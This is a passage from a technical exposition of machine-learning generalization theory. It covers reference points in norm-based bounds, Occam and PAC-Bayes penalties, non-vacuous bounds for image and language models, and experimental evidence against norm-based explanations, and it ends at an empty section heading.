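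Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, analyse this difference in general. They observe that for a linear model with one output, the reference weights affect the ball's location but not its size. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove a bound that grows with the spectral norm of the reference matrix W₀, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, for the same reason as in the two-weight example.

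A small radius in the space of weights does not guarantee low flexibility when the output is not linear in the weights. An example is the class of functions g(Wx), where g is a fixed function that combines several linear outputs and never changes faster than they do. The matrix W must stay within distance B of W₀, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. If W₀ is zero, a finite number of examples is enough for uniform convergence over matrices of all dimensions, although the number can be exponential in B²/ε², where ε is the desired accuracy. If W₀ is not zero, no finite number is enough, even when B = 1 and W₀ is very small. The proof constructs a case where W₀x encodes which of the m training inputs x is, W − W₀ encodes the list of labels, and g picks the right label from the list. The class can then fit any labels on any number of inputs with B = 1.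 With a convex loss, stochastic gradient descent can still learn these models, and the guarantee depends on B and not on the size of W₀.

### Reference matrices in a bound for deep networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a well-known bound that measures part of a network's complexity from a reference point. For each layer i with weight matrix Aᵢ, choose a reference matrix Mᵢ. Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of Aᵢ, and let dᵢ be the distance between Aᵢ and Mᵢ, here the sum of the norms of the rows of Aᵢ − Mᵢ. For a ReLU network with L layers, the bound is proportional to

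(s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) · [(d₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (d_L/s_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2),

divided by the margin and by √m. The reference matrices appear only in the second factor. The first factor, the product of the spectral norms, still measures each layer from zero.

The product comes from the proof, which approximates the network one layer at a time. The later layers can magnify an error in layer i by up to the product of their spectral norms, and the norms of the earlier layers limit how large the input to layer i can be. The bound on how much a change in one layer affects the output is therefore proportional to the product of the other layers' norms.

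Consider a network with ten layers of width 100 in which every weight matrix is 0.99 times the identity matrix. With zero as the reference, each dᵢ is 99 and the expression comes to about 2,860. With the identity as the reference, each dᵢ is 1 and the expression falls to about 29. Bartlett and colleagues recommend the identity for residual networks, whose layers make small changes to their input, and zero for AlexNet, an older image classifier.

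Now let every matrix be 1.99 times the identity, with twice the identity as the reference. Each dᵢ is still 1, but the expression rises to about 15,500. This increase reflects a real effect if we ignore the ReLUs, because each of the other nine layers almost doubles a change in one layer, making it roughly 500 times larger at the output. The reference matrices thus play part of the role of w₀ in a linear model, since we measure distances from them, while the norms in the product multiply those distances.

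The reference point's size sometimes appears in such bounds without this justification. *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019) bounds the complexity of linear networks with d layers whose weights lie within distance r of a random starting point. The bound grows as (r + 1)ᵈ, where the 1 comes from the size of the starting weights. At r = 0 the class contains a single network, so its complexity is 0, but the bound is still positive. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with the product of the spectral norms, but it applies to the class of all networks whose product is below some limit. That class is centred at zero, so the result does not show that a small class around a large reference point must be equally complex.

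The reference matrices must be fixed before the learner sees the data. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, name zero and the network's initial weights as typical choices, although they consider the resulting bounds largely vacuous in practice. Random initial weights are a legitimate reference because they do not depend on the training examples. If the trained weights were allowed as the reference, so that Mᵢ = Aᵢ, every distance and the whole expression would be 0 for any network, including one that had memorized random labels.

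## How a preference for some functions enters a bound

The Rademacher bound penalizes every function in a class equally, but many bounds for trained models do not. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bound for deep networks depends on the trained network's own norms, so of two networks with the same margin, the one with smaller weights usually has the lower bound. Structural risk minimization, a classical motivation for penalizing large weights, also gives each function a penalty that grows with its own norm. Both rank functions that fit the data equally well, so they support the norm-based account better than a bound that uses the largest norm in a class.

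### A separate penalty for each function

A penalty of this kind comes from applying many ordinary bounds at once. Before seeing the data, we divide a large class into subclasses F₁, F₂, … and give each Fₖ a share pₖ of the allowed failure probability δ, where the shares add up to at most 1. We then apply the ordinary bound to each Fₖ with pₖδ in place of δ. The probability that at least one of these bounds fails is at most p₁δ + p₂δ + … ≤ δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold, and every function satisfies the bound for its subclass.

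Structural risk minimization picks the function with the lowest sum of training error and penalty. The chosen function's test error therefore exceeds that of any other function h\* by at most the penalty of h\* plus a small term for the chance that h\* does unusually badly on the sample.

In the toy problem, the number of examples a family needs depends on its share of δ. The straight lines H₁ and the family H₂ are two of the 361 equal-sized families that make up the class H₀ of cubics. If every family gets an equal share, the counting formula requires 774 examples to keep all gaps within 0.1 at 95% confidence, exactly as it does for H₀ as a single class. If we give half of δ to the straight lines and divide the other half equally among the remaining 360 families, the straight lines need only 514 examples, while all the other cubics need 808. If we give the half share to H₂ instead, H₂ needs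 514 examples and the straight lines need 808.

Sterkenburg makes the same point in general. Dividing a class strengthens the guarantee for some functions and weakens it for others, and the theory cannot determine which division is best for a given problem.

To get a norm penalty, we group linear classifiers by the length of their weight vectors. Suppose that the feature vectors have norm at most C and that a classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. The ramp loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer with a margin of at least 1, and decreases linearly in between. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so a bound on it also bounds the error rate. It also changes no faster than ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, so by the contraction lemma the losses of the classifiers with ‖w‖ ≤ B have complexity at most BC/√m.

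Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, uses nested balls around zero with radii r, 2r, 4r and so on. The k-th ball gets a share of 6/(π²k²), and these shares add up to 1. If w is longer than r, the smallest ball that contains it has a radius of less than 2‖w‖. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w therefore satisfies

test error ≤ average ramp loss on the training data + 2C·max(2‖w‖, r)/√m + √(ln(π²k²/(6δ))/(2m)),

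where k is the number of the smallest ball that contains w. The last term grows very slowly, because k increases by only 1 each time the norm doubles.

With C = r = 1, m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, using the exact radius of the smallest ball gives a penalty of about 0.033 for a vector of norm 1 and about 0.34 for one of norm 10. Minimizing such a bound is nearly the same as minimizing the training loss plus λ‖w‖/√m for some constant λ. Common software penalizes the squared norm instead, but Sutherland points out that the two versions produce the same set of solutions as λ varies. People usually choose λ by testing on held-out data. Minimizing the bound would tend to penalize large weights too heavily, since the bound is conservative.

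### Nested balls around another centre

The penalty contains ‖w‖ only because we centered the balls at zero. We could instead center them at another vector w₀, chosen before seeing the data, and keep the same radii and shares. Shifting a ball doesn't change its Rademacher complexity, the contraction lemma still applies, and the ramp loss still lies between 0 and 1. The same derivation therefore gives a bound with ‖w − w₀‖ in place of ‖w‖.

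If w₀ has norm 100, a vector at distance 1 from it has a penalty of 0.033, even though its norm is at least 99. The zero vector now belongs to a ball of radius 128 and has a penalty above 2.5, so its guarantee is useless. The two bounds rank these vectors in opposite orders, although each is a valid 95% guarantee for all weight vectors. Which bound is more useful depends on where the vectors that fit the data lie.

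Zero is a reasonable default center because a ball around zero treats w and −w alike, which suits a learner who has no idea which direction the weights should point in. But this symmetry depends on the choice of features, and it is no longer justified once the learner knows something about the direction.

A learner who cannot decide on a centre can try several. Giving each of K centres a failure probability of δ/K adds at most √(ln K / (2m)) to the bound. For K = 1,000 and m = 10,000, this is about 0.019. For the same m, it reaches 1 only when K is about 10⁸⁶⁸⁶. The learner must still choose the centres before seeing the data. Using the trained weights as the centre amounts to searching a list of every possible weight vector.

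### Short descriptions

We can also divide a class into subclasses of one function each. Such a subclass has no flexibility, so the penalty depends only on the function's share. One way to set the shares is by description length. We write each function as a string of bits using a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. A function h with a codeword of |h| bits gets the share 2^(−|h|).

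Kraft's inequality guarantees that these shares add up to at most 1. To see why, toss a fair coin to write a string bit by bit and stop when a codeword appears. A codeword of n bits appears with probability 2^(−n). No run can end in two different codewords, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the Occam bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

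L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 0.06 for a 100-bit function and about 0.19 for a 1,000-bit function. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook presents this result as a formal justification of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simple explanations. As Sterkenburg notes, the textbook then corrects this impression by concluding that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

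If we exchange the codewords of the 100-bit function and the 1,000-bit function, the set of codewords stays the same, so the code is still a prefix code and the bound still holds. But the penalty is now 0.19 for the first function and 0.06 for the second. If the codewords are programs in a general-purpose language, changing the language can lengthen them by at most the length of a translator. But a 10,000-bit translator could still increase the penalty by up to 0.59 at this sample size.

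The learner must choose the code before seeing the data. Sutherland compares this to a rule on a website where people compete to write the shortest program for a task. By default, the site bans languages created after the contest started.

No code can give every function a short codeword. In any prefix code, at most 2¹⁰⁰ functions can have codewords of 100 bits or fewer. These functions form a finite class, and the Occam penalty for a function with a 100-bit codeword is essentially what the counting formula gives for a class of 2¹⁰⁰ functions. A function with a short codeword therefore has its guarantee because it belongs to a small class that the learner chose in advance, just as f₂ has its guarantee because it belongs to H₂.

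### Priors and posteriors

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the shares with a prior, a probability distribution π over functions. The learner fixes π before seeing the data. Training then produces a second distribution ρ, the posterior, and the learner predicts with a function drawn at random from ρ. The posterior need not come from Bayes' rule.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use a standard version that goes back to McAllester and Maurer. For losses between 0 and 1, it holds for all posteriors at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

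average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)).

The averages are over functions drawn from ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π) is the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over h drawn from ρ. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and large if ρ favours functions to which π gives little probability. If ρ puts all its probability on one function h in a countable class, the divergence is ln(1/π(h)), which plays the same role as |h| ln 2 in the Occam bound.

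For weight vectors, a common choice is a normal distribution. Let the prior have mean w₀ and the posterior mean w, both with variance s² in every coordinate. A draw from the posterior has the form w + sz, where z is standard normal noise, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at this point is

(‖w + sz − w₀‖² − ‖sz‖²) / (2s²) = (‖w − w₀‖² + 2s⟨z, w − w₀⟩) / (2s²).

The term with z averages to zero, so KL(ρ‖π) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²). With s = 0.1, m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the penalty is 0.054 if w is at distance 1 from the prior mean w₀ and 0.50 at distance 10. This distance is the norm of w only if w₀ is zero.

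Ebtekar and colleagues point out a more general invariance. If we apply the same invertible transformation to the prior and the posterior, their densities change by the same factor at corresponding points, so the ratio of the densities stays the same and so does the divergence. Adding a fixed vector to the weights is one such transformation, and multiplying all the weights by 100 is another. Multiplying by 100 makes both the distance between the means and s 100 times larger, and the two changes cancel. In a PAC-Bayes bound, even a distance therefore matters only relative to the prior's spread.

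A larger s reduces the divergence, but the network must then fit the training data with noisier weights. Because of this trade-off, the size of a network's weights can matter even when the prior mean is not zero. In the two-weight network with output uvx, noise of size s in u changes the slope by about 100s if v is near 100, but only by about s if v is near 1. To keep the change in slope equally small, the network with v near 100 needs noise that is 100 times smaller, which makes the divergence 10,000 times larger for a given distance from the prior mean.

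Algorithmic stability is another way to get guarantees, and it does not favour any particular function either. An algorithm is uniformly stable if removing one training example changes its expected loss on any example by at most a small amount β, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that this definition does not restrict the form of the learned function. An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same function has β = 0, however complicated the function is. If the loss is convex and has a limited slope, adding the penalty λ‖w − w₀‖² makes a linear learner stable. The penalty's curvature limits how far one example can move the solution, and this curvature is the same for every w₀.

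### Flexible classes with soft preferences

Some bounds give each function its own penalty. A class can then be flexible enough to fit random noise without weakening the guarantee for the preferred functions. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds can therefore explain much of the generalization that Rademacher complexity and VC dimension do not. Wilson recommends using a large class with a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some functions that does not rule out the others.

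In one experiment, Wilson fitted polynomials to data from three functions of varying complexity. An unpenalized polynomial of degree 2 cannot capture a complicated function, and one of degree 15 can overfit a small sample. A polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that grew with the power of x matched or beat both at every sample size.

This penalty pulls all the coefficients towards zero, and pulls those of higher powers more strongly. Wilson contrasts it with a textbook example by Bishop, in which a Bayesian criterion selects a polynomial of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes that result to a prior that treats all coefficients alike, as an ordinary norm penalty does, and argues that a prior that depends on the degree could have favoured a polynomial of arbitrarily high degree. So after choosing zero as the centre, a learner still has to decide which directions to penalize most.

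Ebtekar and colleagues are less optimistic about soft preferences. They argue that a universal class rules out underfitting, but that nothing guarantees the learner will not overfit unless its preference happens to suit the problem. The two positions are mathematically compatible. Wilson agrees that an unsuitable prior makes the bound loose. The bound still holds in that case, but it gives no assurance about the function the learner found. The preference for low powers worked on the three test problems because their functions suited it.

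### Initial and pretrained weights as centres

For a neural network, an obvious alternative to centring the prior at zero is to centre it at the random initial weights, because training may move them only a short way. Suppose a network has a million weights with a typical size of 0.03, and training changes each by about 0.001. The trained weight vector has a norm of about 30 but is only about 1 away from the initial weights. With s = 0.01, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the PAC-Bayes penalty is 6.7 for a prior centred at zero and 0.22 for a prior centred at the initial weights.

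Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model more for a particular use, takes this further because the starting point already contains most of what the model has learned. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, by rewarding it when an automatic check accepted its answer. Their Occam bound uses a code that describes only the update to the pretrained weights. Coding the whole model at four bits per weight would give a penalty of about 110 for their 456,285 mathematics problems, and any penalty above 1 makes the bound useless.

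Describing only the update is not enough. When the researchers used LoRA, a common method that restricts each update to a low-rank matrix, the bounds for this model were vacuous even at rank 1. They therefore trained a teacher model with ordinary LoRA, then trained a student to imitate it using a method that can reduce an update to as little as one adjustable number. Finally, they rounded the student's adjustable numbers to five levels. The bound still holds because it depends on the final codeword and the fit to the data, regardless of how the learner found the function. The students retained 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy.

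Zhu and colleagues tested mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy on new problems was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. These guarantees cover the compressed student, not the teacher.

The guarantees also require the pretrained weights to be fixed before the training problems are drawn. If the pretraining data contained some of these problems, the pretrained weights, which serve as the centre, would depend on the sample, and the argument would fail for the same reason as when trained weights serve as their own centre.

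### Non-vacuous bounds for image classifiers

A bound is non-vacuous if it guarantees better performance than a trivial standard, such as random guessing. According to Bazinet and colleagues, 2017 work by Dziugaite and Roy helped popularize PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with random weights. Such bounds usually apply to a modified network, with noisy or compressed weights, rather than to the one people would use.

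Bazinet and colleagues get around this by comparing the original network with a surrogate that has a good bound. The original's error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Estimating the disagreement requires only fresh unlabelled examples. They tested the method on a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The original networks had test errors of 0.50% and 5.84%. The table shows the upper bounds on their error rates at 99% confidence.

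| How the surrogate gets its guarantee | What the learner fixes beforehand | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | The random choice of the subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Sample compression: a few examples suffice to rebuild the surrogate | The rebuilding procedure | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Occam bound for a compressed update | A code, and weights pretrained on 20% (MNIST) or 50% (CIFAR10) of the training set | 3.45% | 35.06% |
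| PAC-Bayes | A prior around weights pretrained on 20% (MNIST) or 60–70% (CIFAR10) of the training set | 4.83% | 28.13% |

A norm-based bound for the same networks was about 3 × 10⁸ percent on MNIST and 4 × 10²¹ percent on CIFAR10. But the best results in the table do not explain much about generalization, because the random-subset method is in effect a test on held-out data, with no penalty for flexibility.

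The PAC-Bayes results are similar. A prior may depend on some of the data as long as the bound uses only the rest, and here most of the learning happened while pretraining the prior. The divergence between posterior and prior was only 4.68 on MNIST and 1.62 on CIFAR10, so later training barely moved the distribution. For the compressed updates on CIFAR10, the researchers found that the model improved only marginally after pretraining, if at all. The bounds certify that the networks work, but they don't explain why pretraining on part of the data produced such a good centre for the prior.

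### Non-vacuous bounds for language models

Language models are harder to cover because the words in a text are not independent. In 2024, Lotfi and co-authors obtained non-vacuous bounds by treating each document as one example. Their code described a low-dimensional update to the model's starting weights. But Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that a modern language model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The method therefore required compression by a factor of more than 100, which badly damaged the models. In a second 2024 paper, Lotfi and co-authors turned to individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model predicts one at a time.

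Finzi and colleagues improved the token-level bound by taking into account how much the loss varies. Its main quantity is the complexity per token,

𝒞 ≈ (N/D) · b · ln 2,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and b is the number of bits that the code uses for each parameter. The largest term in the bound is 𝒞 ln V for a vocabulary of V tokens, and ln V is the loss of a model that guesses at random.

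In the worked example, a model has 20 training tokens per parameter, about the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. With three bits per parameter and 50,000 possible tokens, the bound on the loss is about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss of about 2 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is non-vacuous, but it is loose. It allows the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to correct tokens to be six times lower on new data than on the training data.

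This code builds in no preference among the models it can describe. Every setting of the rounded weights takes the same bN bits, so the guarantee is the one for a finite class with 2^(bN) members. It applies only to the loss when each next token is drawn afresh and the preceding text is kept from the training data, not to the loss on entirely new documents.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter code by describing how a model learned instead of listing its weights. A student model generates candidate batches of text from its own current distribution. A stronger teacher, which trains on real data, selects one, and the student trains on it. The code records only which candidate the teacher selected. If the two models largely agree, the teacher can usually select an early candidate, whose number takes few bits to record. The average number of bits per step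 is roughly the divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions, so the total length does not depend directly on the number of parameters.

For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, this code takes about one bit per parameter. With a vocabulary of 50,000, going from four bits to one reduces the two largest terms in the same formula from about 2.0 nats to about 0.64. Qiu and colleagues report that their bound is tighter than the one from even an idealized four-bit code that loses no accuracy, and that it tightens as models grow. At a fixed loss, larger models also had shorter codes than smaller ones, the opposite of what parameter counting would suggest.

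Producing the code would be impractical because the expected number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. But the bound, which covers the student and not the teacher, requires only that the code exists and that its length has a limit. The researchers can calculate that limit by running the teacher and student side by side.

The code also works only if the sender and receiver already share the student's architecture and initial weights, the update rule, the random seed, the batch size and the number of steps. With these fixed, a model has a short code if the student can reach it with little correction from the teacher, whatever the norm of the model's weights. A different architecture or update rule would give short codes to different models.

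## How norm-based explanations fare on neural networks

Experiments since 2016 have mostly contradicted the initially promising idea that small norms explain why neural networks with far more weights than training examples still predict well on new data. But some of the same work also shows that uniform convergence has limits.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on the same images, once with the correct labels and once with random labels. They used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 categories. Random labels have nothing to do with the images, so no classifier can beat guessing on new images. With unchanged settings, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although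 the researchers had expected training to fail or slow down substantially.

| Network on CIFAR10 | Weights | Test accuracy with regularizers | Test accuracy without regularizers | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% |
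| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% |

The regularizers were random cropping of the training images and weight decay, which penalizes the squared norm of the weights. The fully connected networks used only weight decay. After training on random labels, every network had a test accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached a training accuracy of 95.2% on random labels.

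A theorem in the same paper makes the result less surprising. A two-layer ReLU network with 2m + d weights can fit any labels on m distinct inputs with d coordinates. For the CIFAR10 images, which the researchers cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to about 102,000 weights. The smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many.

The experiment almost directly measures Rademacher complexity, with the random labels serving as the coin tosses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such networks probably have a complexity close to 1 on comparable problems with two labels, which makes the Rademacher bound useless.

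An architecture can represent many functions that training never finds, so the set of functions that training can reach could be much smaller than the full class. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), an updated version of the paper, calls the size of this reachable set "effective capacity". Even if the set is much smaller, it is flexible enough to fit noise, because the networks fit random labels with the same training procedure. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the training error on random labels would otherwise have been high.

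This argument rules out uniform convergence over everything that training can reach as an explanation, but not explanations based on the norm of the learned network. A network trained on correct labels may lie in a much smaller norm ball than one trained on random labels. A bound built from nested balls would then penalize the two networks differently, even though their architecture and training procedure are the same.

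### Does a norm penalty matter?

Zhang and colleagues also found that, without random cropping, weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR10 from 85.75% to 86.03%. With random cropping, it lowered the accuracy from 89.31% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, turning off all regularizers reduced the test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, but data augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%. An explicit norm penalty is therefore not the main reason these networks generalize.

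Weight decay can still limit flexibility. For example, the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels when the researchers turned it on. Even without a penalty, training may favour small norms, as gradient descent from zero weights does in linear regression. Comparing training with and without a penalty doesn't test this, because researchers can't simply switch off such a tendency.

A smaller experiment with linear models in kernel features gives more direct evidence. On MNIST, the researchers used a Gaussian kernel to compute the smallest-norm function that fits all the training labels. With raw pixels as input, this function had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to about 390, but the test error fell to 0.6%.

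Comparing norms between two sets of features can be misleading, since larger features need smaller weights. Feature size does not explain the difference here, because a standard Gaussian kernel gives every feature vector a norm of 1. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the linear bound BC/√m rises from about 0.9 to 1.6 while the test error halves.

When the features are fixed, the norm can help to choose among functions. Zhang and colleagues describe ways to construct functions that fit the training data perfectly but predict badly, and these functions have much larger norms than the minimum. However, the norm was a poor guide to which features to use.

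### Ranking thousands of networks

If small norms explain generalization, networks with smaller norms should have smaller gaps between training and test error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this for more than 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven choices, including depth, width, learning rate and weight decay, with three options for each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR10. Repetitions and a second dataset, SVHN (images of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000.

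They tried to train every network to the same loss, because differences in training loss alone could otherwise predict the generalization gap. More than 95% of the networks reached a training accuracy above 99%, but their gaps varied widely.

The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ. For each pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher measure also had the larger gap. Ignoring ties, τ is the fraction of pairs in which this is true minus the fraction in which it is false. It is 1 if the measure ranks the networks correctly and −1 if it ranks them in reverse order.

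A high τ can be misleading. A measure that identified a network's depth perfectly and was otherwise random would get a τ of 0.362 on these networks. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ within groups of networks that differ in only one choice, and averaged the results over all seven choices. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on this stricter score.

| Measure | τ over all networks | Average τ when one choice varies | τ when only depth varies |
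|---|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |
| True gap plus a little random noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 |

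The spectral bound, similar to the one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, did worst. In about 77% of pairs of networks, the one with the higher bound had the smaller generalization gap. Depth accounts for much of this failure, because deeper networks generalized better in this experiment while the bound tended to rise with depth. But the correlation was also negative for each of the other six choices.

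The norm of the weights was almost useless for predicting the generalization gap. One reason is dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. More dropout usually reduced the gap but was associated with larger norms, so the correlation between the norm and the gap was −0.516 when only dropout varied.

The path norm did better. It multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to the output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Its overall τ is barely higher than that of a measure based only on depth, but its stricter score is almost three times as high, so it must capture something besides depth.

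Measuring distance from the initial weights instead of from zero often gives a smaller bound, but that distance predicted the generalization gap less well. Replacing the initial weights with zero in the spectral bound improved its correlation with the gap, though the correlation stayed negative. Choosing a centre that makes a bound smaller therefore does not necessarily make the bound better at predicting which network has the smaller gap.

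The best measure in the table is sharpness, which reflects how easily small changes to the weights damage the fit and does not reward small weights as such. To compute it, the researchers searched for the largest perturbation that keeps the training error at or below 10%, allowing larger weights to change by more, and took its inverse. This resembles the trade-off in PAC-Bayes bounds, where a network that tolerates noisy weights can have a lower penalty.

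These correlations are evidence against norms as an explanation of why some trained networks generalize better than others. A bound can rank networks in the wrong order and still be valid, as long as it exceeds each network's generalization gap, so the correlations are not evidence against uniform convergence. They also do not show that large norms improve generalization, because a training choice such as dropout can affect the norm and the gap separately.

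### Measures that fail in some settings

Averages over many networks can hide consistent failures. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite and colleagues looked for such failures in 24 measures, derived mainly from the same set, using 1.6 million ranking evaluations on CIFAR10 and SVHN. They grouped the comparisons by experimental conditions and found that every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one group.

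This test is demanding, since a measure fails if it does badly in even one environment. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of environments, but only on SVHN. The result applies to all 24 measures, including those that do not use norms, so it also weakens the case for sharpness.

*Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures are also fragile. In its tests of three architectures on CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, minor changes to training that barely affected a network's performance could substantially change its measures. The path norm was the best of the norms in the earlier study, but whether it rises or falls as the training set grows can depend on the learning rate or the variant of gradient descent.

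Gastpar and colleagues prove a limit on all such measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023). For overparameterized models, a bound that depends only on the training data and the learned function cannot be uniformly tight, that is, close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every source of data.

The toy problem with arithmetic modulo 19 illustrates the reason. A learner that returns f₁ has a test error of 0 if f₁ is the true function and 16/19 if f₂ is. The training data and the learned function are the same in both cases, so the bound is too, and it must differ from the test error by at least 8/19 in one of them.

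A bound may also depend on the learning algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues show that even then, if the algorithm is accurate on certain sources of data, no bound can be tight for it on all sources. The same limit applies to norms, margins and sharpness. A measure can be reliable for photographs, for example, if they have some property that it relies on, but using the measure then means assuming that the data have that property.

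### Norms that grow with more data

A bound should also explain why more data helps. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how norms and bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. They stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, which makes networks trained on different amounts of data comparable.

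With m training examples, the test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43). But the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to m. Two published bounds, one of them by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, contain these quantities. Both grew at least as fast as m^0.68, even though they divide by √m. With ten times as much data, the test error would fall by about 63%, while the bounds would become almost five times as large.

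In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, choosing a better centre would not have stopped the ball's radius from growing with m. They trained networks from the same initial weights on two independent training sets to test whether training always ended near the same distant point, in which case a ball around that point might give a useful bound. The distance between the results also grew with m, and any ball that contains both must have a radius of at least half that distance, wherever its centre is.

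This evidence counts against both norms and distances in weight space, although the bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples. The evidence doesn't show that the learned functions form a flexible class, because very different weights can produce similar functions. A better description of the class might have given a bound that shrinks with more data, so Nagarajan and Kolter asked whether any description could work.

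### A learner that defeats uniform convergence

Their answer uses a linear classifier whose inputs each have a signal part and a noise part. The signal part has a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of norm 1/√m. The noise part is a random vector with squared norm about 32 and D coordinates, where D is much larger than m.

The learner starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weights become 2mu, and the noise weights become the sum of the m noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

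On a new example, the signal part contributes 2mu · 2yu = 4y to the output, which always has the correct sign. The noise part contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32√(m/D), because new noise is almost perpendicular to the noise in the training data. If D = 1,000m, this is about 1, and the classifier gets about one in 25,000 new examples wrong.

On a training example, the noise part matches one of the terms in the noise weights. This adds about 32 in the correct direction, for a margin of about 36, so the training error is zero.

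Suppose we reverse the noise part of every training example and leave the signal and the label unchanged. The noise then contributes about −32 and the signal still contributes 4, so the margin is about −28 and the classifier gets every example wrong. But the reversed sample is no more unusual than the original, since the noise is equally likely to point in either direction.

Uniform convergence cannot give a useful bound here. A bound with 75% confidence can exclude a quarter of all possible samples, but it must exclude the same samples for every function. The original sample is excluded with probability at most 1/4, and so is its reversal, so the bound must cover both with probability at least 1/2. It must then allow a gap of almost 1 between test error and sample error, because there is a classifier whose test error is almost 0 but whose error on the reversed sample is 1.

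Zhang and colleagues' random-label result left open whether uniform convergence might succeed for a smaller class of functions, tailored to the algorithm and the data distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter considered the smallest such class, which contains only the functions the learner outputs on typical samples. In their construction, each of these functions has test error of at most some small ε, and the gap between training and test error is also at most ε. Yet every two-sided uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε.

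The learned weights have a norm of about 6√m, and centring on the shared signal weights only reduces the radius to about 5.7√m. Measuring size differently would not help, because the theorem rules out every two-sided bound on this class. The learner's possible outputs form a flexible class even though each of them predicts well, so a guarantee based only on the flexibility of that class cannot explain the learner's success.

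This is consistent with the classical theory, in which uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in binary classification. Learnability requires success on every possible source of data. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain one algorithm's success on one source.

### From the construction to real networks

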